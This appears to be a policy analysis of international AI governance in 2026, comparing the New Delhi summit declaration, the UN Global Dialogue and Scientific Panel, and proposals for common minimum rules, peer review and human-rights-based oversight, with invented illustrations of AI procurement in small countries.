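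The international AI summits, a separate series that began at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, have grown quickly. Almost 120 countries took part in the New Delhi summit in February 2026, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that 86 countries and two organisations endorsed the final declaration. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined them within days, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

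| Forum | Countries | Share of the UN's 193 members | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | 7 members | 4% | Principles and a code of conduct for developers, 2023 |
| OECD | 38 members | 20% | AI principles, 2019 |
| Bletchley Park summit, 2023 | 28 endorsed the declaration | 15% | Declaration on the risks of the most capable models |
| Paris summit, 2025 | About 60 endorsed the declaration | 31% | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI |
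| New Delhi summit, 2026 | 89 endorsed the declaration | 46% | Declaration with voluntary principles |
| Global Dialogue, 2026 | All 193 may attend | 100% | Co-Chairs' summary |

The comparison supports the legitimacy argument, especially for the G7 and the OECD. India belongs to neither, although it has about as many people as all the OECD countries combined. Rebecca Finlay, who co-led the Dialogue's safety session, drew the same contrast more sharply in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), which described the G7 summit in June as a table for heads of state and technology executives, "with the rest of the world looking on". A few weeks later, the Scientific Panel, which has experts from every region, published its first report.

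The summits are harder for supporters of the UN to answer, because they grew from 28 endorsing countries to 89 in a little over two years without a General Assembly resolution. But their membership is not secure, because each host decides whom to invite and what to prioritise, and governments can decline to sign, as the Carnegie Endowment notes the United States and the United Kingdom did in Paris. The New Delhi declaration contains only voluntary principles, according to CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* (2026), so it does not bind the countries that endorsed it. The UN gives small countries a permanent right to attend, even when the next host has other priorities.

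However, the UN advisory body's count of 118 countries outside all seven prominent AI initiatives covers only initiatives outside the UN. In a footnote, the body says it left out UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and two General Assembly resolutions of 2024, one on safe and trustworthy AI and one on capacity-building. Every UN member could take part in those, so the claim that most countries have had "no say" is too strong. They have had a say in general principles, but hardly any in the smaller forums where the main AI powers discuss what developers of frontier models should do.

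### Ravindran's argument for common minimum rules

Ravindran heads the Wadhwani School of Data Science and AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras and founded its Centre for Responsible AI, according to ThePrint's *IIT-M professor appointed to UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). UN India's *Indian professor among 40 experts on new UN AI panel* reports that he is the only Indian among the Panel's 40 members, whom the UN chose from more than 2,600 candidates. He chaired the working group on safe and trusted AI at the New Delhi summit and led the committee that drafted India's national AI governance guidelines.

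He set out his argument in an interview with the newspaper *Indian Express* on 22 June 2026. According to Ease My Prep's *An expert member of the world's first global scientific body on AI* (2026), a summary for candidates for India's civil service examination, he argued that if every country writes its own rules, companies have to comply with many different requirements. This can slow innovation, and companies may offer their products only in countries with "friendly" regulation.

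Many governments defend data sovereignty, the principle that a country's own laws govern the data generated there, as protection against foreign companies. Ravindran argued that if countries go further and insist that all AI development stay within their borders, power will concentrate in the few that already have the infrastructure. The reasoning is presumably that a country without enough computing power can keep its data at home but cannot do much with it, while today's leaders would continue using their own data and machines and the gap would grow.

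Ravindran's main concern was for countries that use AI but don't develop it. Many in Asia and Africa lack the capacity to write robust regulations and could become "digital colonies", dependent on the countries that develop the technology. Globally agreed minimum regulations would give them some protection without each having to build a large regulator first. He also compared AI with biological and chemical weapons, which international treaties already cover, because someone could misuse AI to develop new weapons of these kinds.

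The proposal for minimum regulations is hard to reconcile with what Ravindran told Nidhi Singh of Carnegie India in *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026), a podcast published three days earlier. He discussed a guidance note on AI governance that his working group had written for the summit and that 22 countries had endorsed. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address but does not prescribe solutions. Ravindran said almost none of those countries would have supported a prescriptive note. He did not think it was a good idea "to make something prescriptive at the global level", because every country has its own concerns.

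The two positions are compatible only if the common minimum is small. For example, governments could agree that companies must test high-risk systems and report serious incidents, and leave each country to decide which uses to allow. A detailed global code would have the problem that Ravindran himself described.

### Science for the Panel, politics for the Dialogue

In the *Indian Express* interview, Ravindran also said that the Panel deals with the science of AI, while the Dialogue deals with policy and politics. His own case for minimum regulations therefore belongs in the Dialogue. The Panel could, for example, report how often AI systems fail in languages with little training data, but governments would have to decide whether to require better performance before a company may sell such a system to schools.

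*UN Bets on Science to Steady AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 2026) reports that Guterres explained this arrangement in New Delhi by saying that policy "cannot be built on guesswork". On 19 June, in *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*, India's UN ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), aligned India with the Group of 77 and China and asked that the Panel's work remain firmly anchored in the mandate that governments had agreed.

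The line is less clear for individual experts. Ravindran sits on an Indian expert committee whose work will shape how the country regulates AI and positions itself in global discussions, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. He therefore gives both scientific and political advice, though this does not make him a government delegate on the Panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to produce credible ones. He calls the balance fragile, which seems right, since few governments would read the assessments of a Panel that had no links to them.

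### An illustration: a country that imports all its AI

In this invented example, a small country develops no AI of its own. Its health ministry wants to buy software that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and a foreign company sells a good product. The company would make $500,000 in profit from the contract, before the cost of complying with the country's AI law.

The country and four neighbours of similar size have each passed a different law. Each law has its own risk categories, paperwork and tests, and complying with any one of them costs the company $600,000. The company would lose $100,000 in each country, so it doesn't sell in any of them. If the five governments accepted the same tests and documents, the company would pay the $600,000 once, earn $2.5 million from the five contracts, and supply its software to all five countries.

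Money does not solve every conflict between national laws. Suppose the company's home country requires it to collect records of how hospitals use the software, so that the home regulator can check for dangerous errors. Suppose also that the importing country's data law forbids hospitals to send patient records abroad. The company cannot obey both laws, so the ministry must either go without the product or waive its law and lose control of its patients' data. Under a common rule, hospitals could keep the records on local servers and send only anonymous error reports abroad.

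This result depends on a small market and a high fixed cost. India or the European Union could keep its own rules and still attract the company, because $600,000 would be a minor expense in such a large market. The example also fits medical software better than a general chatbot, which people can often use online before their government has approved it. With chatbots, the danger is that no effective rule applies, and a minimum standard would help instead by giving the government something to enforce.

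Common tests could also help companies in poorer countries. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that developers there could show compliance under several legal systems without paying repeatedly for the same certification. In Geneva, Guterres said that if countries align how they test systems and measure risk, "safety travels with the technology", while a patchwork of incompatible rules raises costs and "protects no one".

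### India's Trusted AI Commons

Shared tests do little to help the ministry in the illustration if they do not suit its hospitals, which have older X-ray machines and different patients. The Trusted AI Commons, one of the main results of Ravindran's working group, is an online repository meant to address this problem. It holds benchmarks, testing protocols and good practices for AI in places with little money or data. Ravindran told Singh that countries in the Global South often lack the tools to test frontier models, and that researchers have only begun to work out what safety means there. Several groups have built suitable tests, but the people who need them may not know they exist.

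India is to host the repository. It will offer open resources under liberal licences, and the IndiaAI Mission, the government's AI programme, must find an organisation to run it, according to SuperKalam's *Guardrails in AI growth to protect developing nations*, another summary of the *Indian Express* interview. The OECD has agreed to highlight the material in its repositories. Ravindran also reported support from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

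The Commons did not receive enough money to develop new tests, so it will begin by collecting and promoting existing ones. Ravindran hopes that researchers will later fill the gaps this reveals. In June 2026 his group was still gathering material and had not opened the repository. Even a well-stocked collection would solve only part of the importing country's problem, because the health ministry could use the tests to find out that a product misses too many cases of tuberculosis, but not to make the company improve it.

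### A seat without bargaining power

The main weakness of both arguments is that the leading AI powers can listen to 193 governments and then do as they like. The United States in particular opposes governments using the Dialogue to reach common understandings. Chatham House accepts that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities remain concentrated in the United States and China, that many other countries depend on technology they do not control, and that nothing that came out of Geneva can bind either power.

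A large market often gives a country more influence than a seat in negotiations. The European Union can influence foreign companies because they want to sell there, which the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, describes as what is known as the "Brussels Effect". Ravindran wants India to use its market in a similar way. When Singh asked him what fair access to the most capable models would look like, Ravindran said he did not have a good answer. He thought India should try to join the "two countries" that have such models, use access to its large market as leverage, and negotiate with governments instead of companies. That may work for India, with its 1.4 billion people, but it does not help a country with a market as small as Belize's.

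Emrys Schoemaker, who runs a digital governance lab at the Geneva Graduate Institute, goes further in *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026) and doubts that universal membership gives weak states much choice. Schoemaker counts four competing models within a few weeks in July: the UN's, China's, an American-led alliance on chips and minerals, and a proposal by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind for an industry-funded standards body in the United States. Governments with little capacity must decide which to align with, and joining one lends it legitimacy. On this view, a country can have a seat in Geneva and still only choose among models that others designed.

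The best reply is that small countries can combine their markets and expertise. In the illustration, none of the five countries could attract the company alone, but together they were worth $2.5 million to it. Chatham House recommends such coalitions. Some would pool computing resources, as the European Union and Brazil are trying to do with partners. Others would bring governments, researchers and AI laboratories together to write practical standards for tasks such as detecting deepfakes. Governments can form these groups without the UN, but the Dialogue makes it easier to find partners and to keep groups from writing incompatible rules.

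In Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a modest form of international agreement, which Chatham House supports. Countries would aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, with shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and evaluation methods that work in many languages. This would make it cheaper for countries other than the United States and China to check what they buy, though it would not reduce those two countries' lead. Chatham House admits that bad handling could make fragmentation worse, but the countries that want the proposal can start without waiting for the two powers.

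### Whom would common rules favour?

Common rules can also do harm if the strongest countries write them. A large American company can afford a test that costs tens of millions of dollars, but that cost may stop a new company in Kenya. According to SuperKalam, the *Indian Express* interview also raised the worry that global regulation could turn into a "non-proliferation" regime, like the one for nuclear technology, that leaves AI development to a few powerful countries. The nuclear treaty, which India has never joined, recognises five states with nuclear weapons and is meant to keep all others from having them.

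At the General Assembly in September, Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, urged countries to agree on common safety requirements for the most capable models, while India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, insisted that countries should be free to create their own models. Both aims are reasonable, but they can conflict, because a safety requirement that applies equally to all developers still favors those that already have the staff and computing power to meet it.

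Even when every country is a member, those that draft an agreement have an advantage. The United States led the work on the first of the two General Assembly resolutions on AI in 2024, and China led the second. But for countries that do not develop AI, staying away would be worse than taking part. The OECD's principles and the European Union's laws affect outsiders even if they had no part in writing them. In a common forum, these countries can at least ask for cheaper tests, longer deadlines for small developers or exemptions for research. The content of an agreement also matters, because limits on training powerful models might restrict who can build AI, while a minimum standard for what companies may sell to hospitals and schools would not.

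Finlay's favourite precedent is civil aviation. In 1944 governments agreed a treaty founding the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which replaced a patchwork of national rules, and flying became much safer over the following decades. But ICAO can adopt technical standards that its members must follow unless they give notice that their own rules differ, and the Dialogue has no such power. ICAO also began without some countries, including the Soviet Union, which joined only in 1970. The precedent is good evidence for common rules but weaker evidence that all countries must take part from the start.

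Some people who share Ravindran's fear of dependence prefer to build national models. On 17 November 2026, Vivek Raghavan, co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, warned that foreign models could turn India into a "digital colony" and called for sovereign technology, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Raghavan has a commercial interest in this approach, but Ravindran partly agrees with him, since he also wants India to have its own frontier models. Few other developing countries have the people, money and market to try. For the rest, agreements with other countries are more realistic protection, even if they have to begin with something as modest as a common form for reporting incidents.

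## The case for permanent institutions instead of another declaration

A common form for reporting AI incidents is of little use unless someone designs it, collects the completed forms and notices when a government stops sending them. On 29 June 2026, a week before the Geneva meeting, three staff members of AI Safety Asia, a non-governmental organisation, urged the Dialogue to set up arrangements for doing this kind of work. In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) predicted that some diplomat in Geneva would declare that AI must benefit all of humanity. They thought this set too low a bar for the meeting, because almost nobody can disagree with it. By "architecture" they meant the institutions, evidence and resources that allow countries to act on such a declaration.

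### What AI Safety Asia asked for

Bąk and colleagues write from the perspective of Asia and the Pacific, where, in their account, AI systems are arriving faster than the rules and expertise needed to evaluate them. They feared that many people would attend the Dialogue and then ignore its results. To prevent this, they wanted the first session to end with:

- a limited set of workstreams, in order of priority;
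- named stewards for the workstreams, from a balanced mix of regions;
- a clear reporting cycle;
- a formal route for stakeholders' evidence to reach the deliberations.

These ordinary administrative tools depend on each other. Other governments can ask a named steward why nothing has happened, the reporting cycle sets a date for the answer, and evidence from stakeholders makes it harder to overstate progress. Together, they should regularly show which policies work, where governments fail to carry them out and what help they need.

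The article also treats capacity-building as the foundation of AI governance, not a separate development concern. Countries cannot apply a law on AI without trained regulators, judges, auditors and procurement officials, who need testing tools that work in local languages. Bąk and colleagues argue that richer countries should care about this too. If a regulator in Southeast Asia cannot evaluate a frontier model, harm becomes harder to detect and respond to everywhere, because companies sell the same systems worldwide. Governments without their own experts also negotiate from a weak position with model suppliers, and may in effect leave their lawmaking to foreign consultants.

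Gig workers, women targeted by AI-enabled abuse and researchers who work in local languages often notice harms that developers miss. Bąk and colleagues also want official lists of AI risks to include these harms, and they want reviewers to check whether these groups' evidence shaped the Dialogue's conclusions.

The article's most specific proposal is a standing mechanism for catastrophic and existential risk, meaning harm on the scale of a global disaster or even human extinction. It would be a dedicated workstream with members from all regions and a mandate to commission independent technical assessments. Governments and researchers from the Global Majority would help write the risk frameworks instead of inheriting them from frontier laboratories. The article describes no other workstream and does not name the other subjects that should make the short list. Governments had already shown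 that they did not want to choose among the resolution's seven subjects.

### What the New Delhi declaration leaves undone

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi is a good example of what Bąk and colleagues object to, though they do not name it. The text covers seven themes, from skills to energy use, and its endorsers include the United States, China and Russia. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and in six places the endorsers only "take note" of a charter, platform, playbook or similar initiative.

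One of the declaration's themes is human capital. The endorsers recognise the importance of training public officials, among other things, and take note of voluntary principles for reskilling and a playbook on workforce development. The declaration has no target for the number of officials to be trained, no deadline, no budget and no office to which governments could report. If a country that endorsed it trains nobody, other governments will not learn of this through the declaration.

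This invented example shows how the same promise might work with the tools from the AI Safety Asia article. Two ministers, one from Africa and one from Europe, act as stewards for a workstream on training regulators. Every spring, each participating government reports how many of its procurement officials can assess an AI product. Universities and civil society groups send in their own figures, which may be lower. At the next Dialogue, the stewards present the gaps, and governments with spare training places offer them to countries that lack teachers. Everything remains voluntary, so the minister can still do nothing, but other people will know about it.

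Konstantinos Komaitis reached a similar conclusion in DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), a commentary from a research lab of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. He found no specific commitments in the declaration on enforceable safety standards or a shared research agenda, and no concrete mechanisms against known harms such as biased systems and the misuse of surveillance. He was particularly struck that it mentions neither the Scientific Panel nor the Dialogue, which was then less than five months away. The text therefore did not require anyone to bring the summit's results to Geneva.

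This criticism of the declaration is fair, but it is a little too harsh on the summit, because the Trusted AI Commons, India's planned collection of tests, has a host and a working group. The Commons still has the weakness that worries the critics, since its future depends on one government's programme and no other government has promised to keep it going.

### How the Universal Periodic Review works

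As inspiration for the follow-up, Bąk and colleagues suggest the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN member states examine each other's human rights records. They give it one sentence. The General Assembly created the review in 2006, together with the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 states in Geneva. According to UNDG's *Universal Periodic Review*, a guide for UN country staff, reviewers measure each country against the UN Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the treaties it has ratified, humanitarian law and its own voluntary pledges. A review has four stages:

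1. The government writes a national report. The UN human rights office adds a compilation of findings by UN bodies and a summary of submissions from non-governmental organisations and national human rights institutions.
2. The government presents its report in a session of three and a half hours. All UN members may ask questions and make recommendations, and a "troika" of three states acts as rapporteur.
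3. The government supports or merely "notes" each recommendation. The Council then adopts the final report.
4. About four and a half years later, the next review examines what the government has done about the recommendations it accepted.

The Council holds three review sessions a year with up to 14 countries each, enough to reach all 193 UN members in one cycle, according to the Center for Global Law and Justice's *Universal Periodic Review*. The General Assembly told the Council to consider each country's capacity-building needs. One voluntary fund helps delegations take part, and another helps countries carry out recommendations.

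The review has no penalties, but governments do act on some of the recommendations. UPR Info's *Beyond promises* (2014), a study of the first cycle, found that two and a half years after their review, countries had fully or partly carried out 48% of all recommendations and 55% of those they had accepted. These figures probably overstate the review's effect, since a government will readily accept advice it already planned to follow, and "partly" can mean very little. Mozambique is a more persuasive example. According to UNDG, the government, civil society and the UN turned the recommendations into one action plan with agreed baselines and indicators, and the UN built parts of it into its development programme for the country. This is close to the link between review and capacity-building that Bąk and colleagues want for AI.

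The review does not work when the government under review stays away. The United States skipped its session in November 2025. The Council postponed it by a year, but the American delegation did not attend on 10 November 2026 either. In ABC News' *The US to become first nation to fully shun a UN Human* (2026), a State Department spokesperson says that Washington gives "no credibility" to the Council, and the Council says that it cannot review a country without that country's participation. ISHR, a human rights organisation, describes the United States in *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) as the first state to ignore the procedure completely, and considers that its absence seriously undermines the principle of treating all countries equally. Bąk and colleagues wrote after the first missed session but do not discuss it.

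### What a similar review of AI policy would involve

Governments would first need to agree on a standard for the review. Human rights reviewers can use treaties, but on AI most countries have accepted only general texts, such as UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI and the Global Digital Compact. Since the human rights review also covers voluntary pledges, an AI review could begin with what governments have promised at summits. However, the New Delhi declaration contains almost nothing that a reviewer could check. A declaration with numbers and dates would be more useful, so the choice between declarations and institutions is less stark than the title of the AI Safety Asia article suggests.

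The three sets of documents would be easy to copy. A government would describe its AI laws, its regulators and its own use of AI in public services. ITU, UNESCO and other UN bodies would compile what they know about the country. Companies, researchers and civil society groups would supply the third set, which would give them a formal way to take part. The Scientific Panel could provide evidence on what tends to work, but it is not allowed to recommend policies, so the recommendations would have to come from other governments. Connected by Data's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also calls for the public to take part in any such review, on the grounds that the people a policy is meant to help should be able to see the benefit.

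In the earlier example of an invented country whose health ministry imports software for reading chest X-rays, a reviewing government might recommend that the ministry test such software on its older X-ray machines before buying it. The ministry accepts the recommendation but explains that it has nobody who can run the test. A third country offers to train two engineers. At the next review, the other governments ask how many products the ministry has tested and how many it has turned down.

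Time would be a serious obstacle. The Human Rights Council reviews about 42 countries a year, which takes 147 hours of meetings. The Dialogue lasts two days. If it met seven hours a day and did nothing else, it could review four countries a year at the same pace and would need 48 years to review every UN member. Governments would have to create a separate working group, make the reviews much shorter, or take one subject at a time.

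A cycle of four and a half years is also too slow for AI. A country reviewed in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, would not be reviewed again until the spring of 2027. A short written report every year, with full reviews only for countries that ask for one, would suit AI better and cost less.

The other difficulty is that the human rights review examines states, while companies make most of the important decisions about frontier models. Reviewers could ask the companies' home governments what they require of them, but the most important of these governments are the United States and China, and the United States has just shown that it can easily ignore a review. A review that depends on consent would probably cover the countries that buy AI much better than those that make it.

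### Three other designs

The NYU Center on International Cooperation proposed a more detailed plan in January 2026. Its Global AI Governance Roadmap would be a single document with six annexes, grouped under three pillars:

- *Managing risks.* A common framework for evaluating frontier models, and a declaration on information integrity that covers elections and the labelling of synthetic media.
- *Distributing rewards.* A framework for access to computing power, data and skills, and minimum standards for governments' own use of AI.
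- *Aligning rules.* A mechanism for making national rules compatible, and a paper with options for coordinating the many institutions that deal with AI.

The plan runs for 24 months. In the first six, governments hold consultations and endorse the list of annexes. A year of thematic roundtables follows, with technical briefs from the Scientific Panel. In the last six months, governments negotiate the text, from a zero draft to a final version for the General Assembly. A small secretariat would coordinate the work, and a reference group of governments and stakeholders would help keep the procedure transparent and participation balanced.

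Governments cannot easily fit this timetable into the UN calendar. If the 24 months began when the paper appeared, negotiations would open in July 2027 and end in January 2028. The second Dialogue meets in May 2027, and governments will review the Compact at the end of that year, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Advancing AI Governance through Practical, Contextualized Policy Ideas*. The Roadmap's negotiations would therefore open just after the Dialogue and end just after the review. The Center is also undecided about how strong the text should be. It wants "enforceable expectations" for online platforms in the annex on information integrity, but elsewhere describes the annexes as "frameworks rather than binding obligations". One of the six annexes is itself a declaration, although the proposal is meant as an alternative to another declaration.

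In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (2026), Daniel Stauffacher of the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace proposes far fewer binding rules and divides AI governance into three layers. A treaty would cover only extreme cross-border risks, namely loss of human control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. Countries would cooperate voluntarily on technical matters such as incident reports and evaluation methods. Everything else, including rules on content, data and industrial policy, would remain national.

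Stauffacher bases his proposal on the regulation of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on stricter standards only for the banks whose collapse would endanger the global system, which they identified by size and by a judgement of how much other institutions depended on them. For AI, he proposes a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ floating-point operations (the individual calculations used to train a model), together with demonstrated capabilities well beyond earlier models. The computing threshold is ten to a hundred times the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. He admits that any fixed number becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less computing power, so he would have the Scientific Panel review the threshold regularly.

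In return, countries without frontier models would get help with AI, including shared regional computing centres and open models that they can adapt to their own languages and legal systems, such as Apertus, which two Swiss universities developed. Stauffacher models this bargain on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states accepted restrictions in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Many developing countries feel that the nuclear powers did not keep their side, so he wants the help with AI to arrive early and with real funding.

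*Want AI you can trust?*, an Atlantic Council commentary published after the Geneva meeting, proposes a network of AI safety, security and trust institutes that would not depend on a treaty or other negotiated text. Some institutes would be government bodies and others independent. Like the internet, the network would have common standards and no central authority. The institutes would report AI incidents in the same format, exchange benchmarks and evaluation methods, and keep measuring which countries have the capacity to carry out their own AI policies. Regional groups would adapt the work to local conditions. The commentary's main argument is that technical cooperation can start now, without waiting for political agreement, which will be slow.

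### Where the designs differ

| Proposal | Who decides | Who pays | What others review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bąk and colleagues | Stewards lead workstreams; no rule for final decisions | Not specified | How governments carry out shared principles |
| NYU Center on International Cooperation | Governments negotiate, with advice from stakeholders | Voluntary trust fund, existing UN support | Frontier models and governments' own AI systems |
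| Stauffacher | Governments by treaty on extreme risks; each country on the rest | Development banks and donors | Models above the threshold, and the threshold itself |
| Atlantic Council | The institutes, without a central authority | Not specified | AI systems, incidents and countries' capacity |

The most important difference is in the last column. Governments can review each other's policies with fairly little technical knowledge, as they do with human rights. Reviewing a frontier model requires access to it, and the NYU Center on International Cooperation acknowledges that this depends on the companies' cooperation. Stauffacher would presumably make cooperation a duty under the treaty, but he does not describe inspections or say what happens to a developer that refuses.

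The designs also give stakeholders different amounts of influence. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants stakeholders to contribute at every stage but leaves all negotiated decisions to governments. Bąk and colleagues go further by asking for proof that the contributions had an effect. In the Atlantic Council's network, independent institutes would do much of the work themselves, which is faster but leaves it unclear who they answer to.

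Two of the plans would require the Scientific Panel to do more than its mandate allows. The NYU Center on International Cooperation wants the Panel to help develop the evaluation framework and recommend benchmarks, and Stauffacher wants it to review a legal threshold. The Panel could report that a threshold no longer captures the most capable models, but governments would have to set the new one.

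### Money and the power to decide

The Dialogue has no new money from the UN's regular budget and no power to bind states. Bąk and colleagues acknowledge that their values need resources, but do not suggest who should provide those resources. Some of their proposals are cheap. Naming a steward costs almost nothing, and the Co-Chairs could propose workstreams in their summary without asking governments to negotiate. But new Co-Chairs take over every year and may prefer other subjects. Independent technical assessments of frontier models are expensive, and the article does not settle how to cover that cost.

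The NYU Center on International Cooperation takes the funding problem more seriously. It notes the missing budget, keeps the secretariat small and suggests a voluntary trust fund for computing power and data. Such a fund would be uncertain, because donors can leave at any time and tend to pay for what interests them. Stauffacher would seek much larger sums from development banks, including through the next replenishment of IDA, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries. These banks finance power supply, networks and training, so they could pay for the access side of his bargain, but they are less likely to fund the staff who would run the treaty. The Atlantic Council does not propose a source of funding.

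Governments can change the rules on the Dialogue's power to decide. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* points out that they could add a negotiated outcome to the Dialogue or start work on a legal instrument. They could equally shut down the UN's work on AI. The NYU Center on International Cooperation also relies on governments being able to change the rules when it sends the Roadmap to the General Assembly. Stauffacher calls the Dialogue and the Panel a legitimate forum for negotiating the binding core. His core includes military misuse of AI, but he overlooks that the resolution excludes this from the work of both bodies. Governments would have to negotiate that part somewhere else or amend the resolution.

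Even a permanent institution needs continued political support. António Guterres, who has supported the Dialogue from the start, leaves office on 31 December 2026. Chatham House notes that his successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but could give it less attention. Chatham House recommends that the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies take charge of linking the Dialogue with other initiatives.

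### New bodies and old ones

Diplomats at the United Nations Foundation's meeting in February 2026 warned against both "mandate drift" and duplication. Workstreams, a secretariat and a review procedure could easily lead to both. Chatham House cites the Scientific Panel's count of more than 40 types of AI governance instruments worldwide. The Global Network Initiative complained in July that the Dialogue's purpose and its relationship to summits like the one in New Delhi remained unclear.

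The NYU Center on International Cooperation replies that the Roadmap would assign work to existing bodies, such as standards to ITU and the international standards organisation ISO, and would itself provide only a common political frame. It still expects resistance. It compares the situation to international tax, where a UN convention and a process led by the OECD and the G20 run side by side and have raised worries about duplication. One of the three models it wants governments to consider for better coordination is a new AI Governance Council, which could add to the duplication.

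The Atlantic Council has the most convincing answer. It thinks enough organisations already exist and wants to connect them, so its plan needs common formats more than new offices. In 2006, the General Assembly similarly required the human rights review to complement, not duplicate, the work of the expert committees that monitor treaties.

Bąk and colleagues propose a standing mechanism for catastrophic risk but do not address its partial overlap with the Scientific Panel and national AI safety institutes. They could reasonably have argued that a body that commissioned new assessments on behalf of all regions would do something neither does now, because the Panel works from existing research and the institutes answer mainly to their own governments.

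### Can principles come first?

Despite his criticism in the DFRLab commentary, Komaitis called the New Delhi declaration a necessary step. Earlier AI summits did not produce binding standards either, and a broadly accepted set of principles gives later negotiators something to build on. The history of the Universal Periodic Review supports him. The UN adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 as a statement of principles without legal force, and it became one of the standards for the review 58 years later. That delay also supports the impatience of Bąk and colleagues, because a similar one would postpone a review of AI policy until the 2080s.

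Supporters of permanent institutions accept the need for principles but object that each government interprets them by itself. They argue that a reporting cycle would at least expose the differences. The NYU Center on International Cooperation goes further, claiming that cooperation on climate, migration and pandemics advanced only after governments had combined scattered initiatives into one agreement with annexes. The precedents are weaker than this suggests. When governments adopted the World Health Organization's pandemic agreement in May 2025, they had not yet agreed on its annex on sharing pathogens.

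A harder version of the objection is that the United States may have signed in New Delhi only because the wording was weak. It had stayed out of the Paris declaration a year earlier. Stauffacher offers a reason why rivals might accept binding rules, which is that obligations would depend on what a model can do and so apply equally to American and Chinese developers. The Atlantic Council would start without a political agreement. Bąk and colleagues do not discuss the trade-off between strong wording and American participation, which matters more for some of their demands than for others. Willing governments can train regulators and report on their progress without the United States, but a standing mechanism for catastrophic risk could do much less if the countries that host the leading developers stayed away.

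## The case for human rights and real participation

Many civil society groups think that international human rights law already provides a standard for reviewing how governments handle AI. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions asked governments to answer for their AI policies in the existing Universal Periodic Review, which AI Safety Asia had suggested as inspiration for a new review procedure. They also wanted people affected by AI to help shape the Dialogue's conclusions.

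The coalitions wrote this joint report after the Geneva meeting. A member organisation announced it on 27 July 2026 in Derechos Digitales' *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), and the Global Network Initiative posted the full text four days later. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* gives the date as 20 September 2024, which must be a mistake because governments had not yet agreed to hold a Dialogue by then.

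### Why start from human rights law?

One of the five coalitions, MAP-AI (Multistakeholder Approaches to Participation in AI Governance), began as a project for the New Delhi summit. The Global Network Initiative and the Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi run it. In *Oral Input into the Informal Stakeholder Consultation*, for the Co-Chairs' consultation on 18 March, Hickock (2026) argued that the Dialogue has a clear mandate to deal with human rights because resolution 79/325 lists them. Hickock added that many other AI summits neglect them. The network asked for a moratorium on uses of AI that violate human rights law, and for a way to track whether governments and companies keep their commitments.

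In their written submission, the Centre for Communication Governance and the Global Network Initiative added that a shared legal framework makes commitments from different countries easier to compare and criticise. The Initiative's 125 members, which include companies and investors, endorsed the submission, so support for this approach extends beyond civil society.

The Global Digital Rights Coalition (2026) wanted the Dialogue to move beyond earlier summits' "narrow focus" on AI safety. It asked governments to deal with harms people already experience, such as the exploitation of workers who label data and the abuse of women online. Before the meeting, Research ICT Africa's *Understanding the AI Governance Dialogue and what it means for Africans* (2026) listed the erosion of human rights among the problems that stakeholders hoped to address. Research ICT Africa expected the process to produce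 non-binding norms and, with luck, UN resolutions.

Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made the strongest case for human rights in Geneva. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Respecting, protecting and promoting human rights*, he told delegates that a new drug goes through 10 to 15 years of trials and reviews, and asked whether anyone takes the same care with AI. He rejected the idea that regulation stifles innovation, arguing that people trust medicines, cars and aircraft because safety standards exist. He added that human rights law is already binding.

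Human rights law binds states, however. Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, but these are not a treaty. The law is also general. Jhalak Kakkar, who heads the Centre for Communication Governance, told the same session that courts will have to reinterpret old rights. Freedom of thought, for example, may need to cover manipulation by systems that hold information about a user's weaknesses. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, a Moroccan minister and AI researcher, doubted that this would be easy, because it is hard to measure how an algorithm has affected a child's mind. Governments can draw a common set of questions about AI from human rights law, but regulators and judges still have to work out many of the answers.

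### Checking for harm before release

In a hypothetical example, a government wants to buy software that flags suspected welfare fraud. The supplier tests it on 100,000 honest claimants, of whom 90,000 speak the majority language and 10,000 a minority language. The software wrongly flags 1,800 majority-language speakers (2%) and 600 minority-language speakers (6%). The overall error rate is 2.4%, which the supplier can advertise as low. A human rights impact assessment would compare the two groups and find that minority-language speakers are three times as likely to be wrongly flagged. The government could then demand a better product or decide not to buy one.

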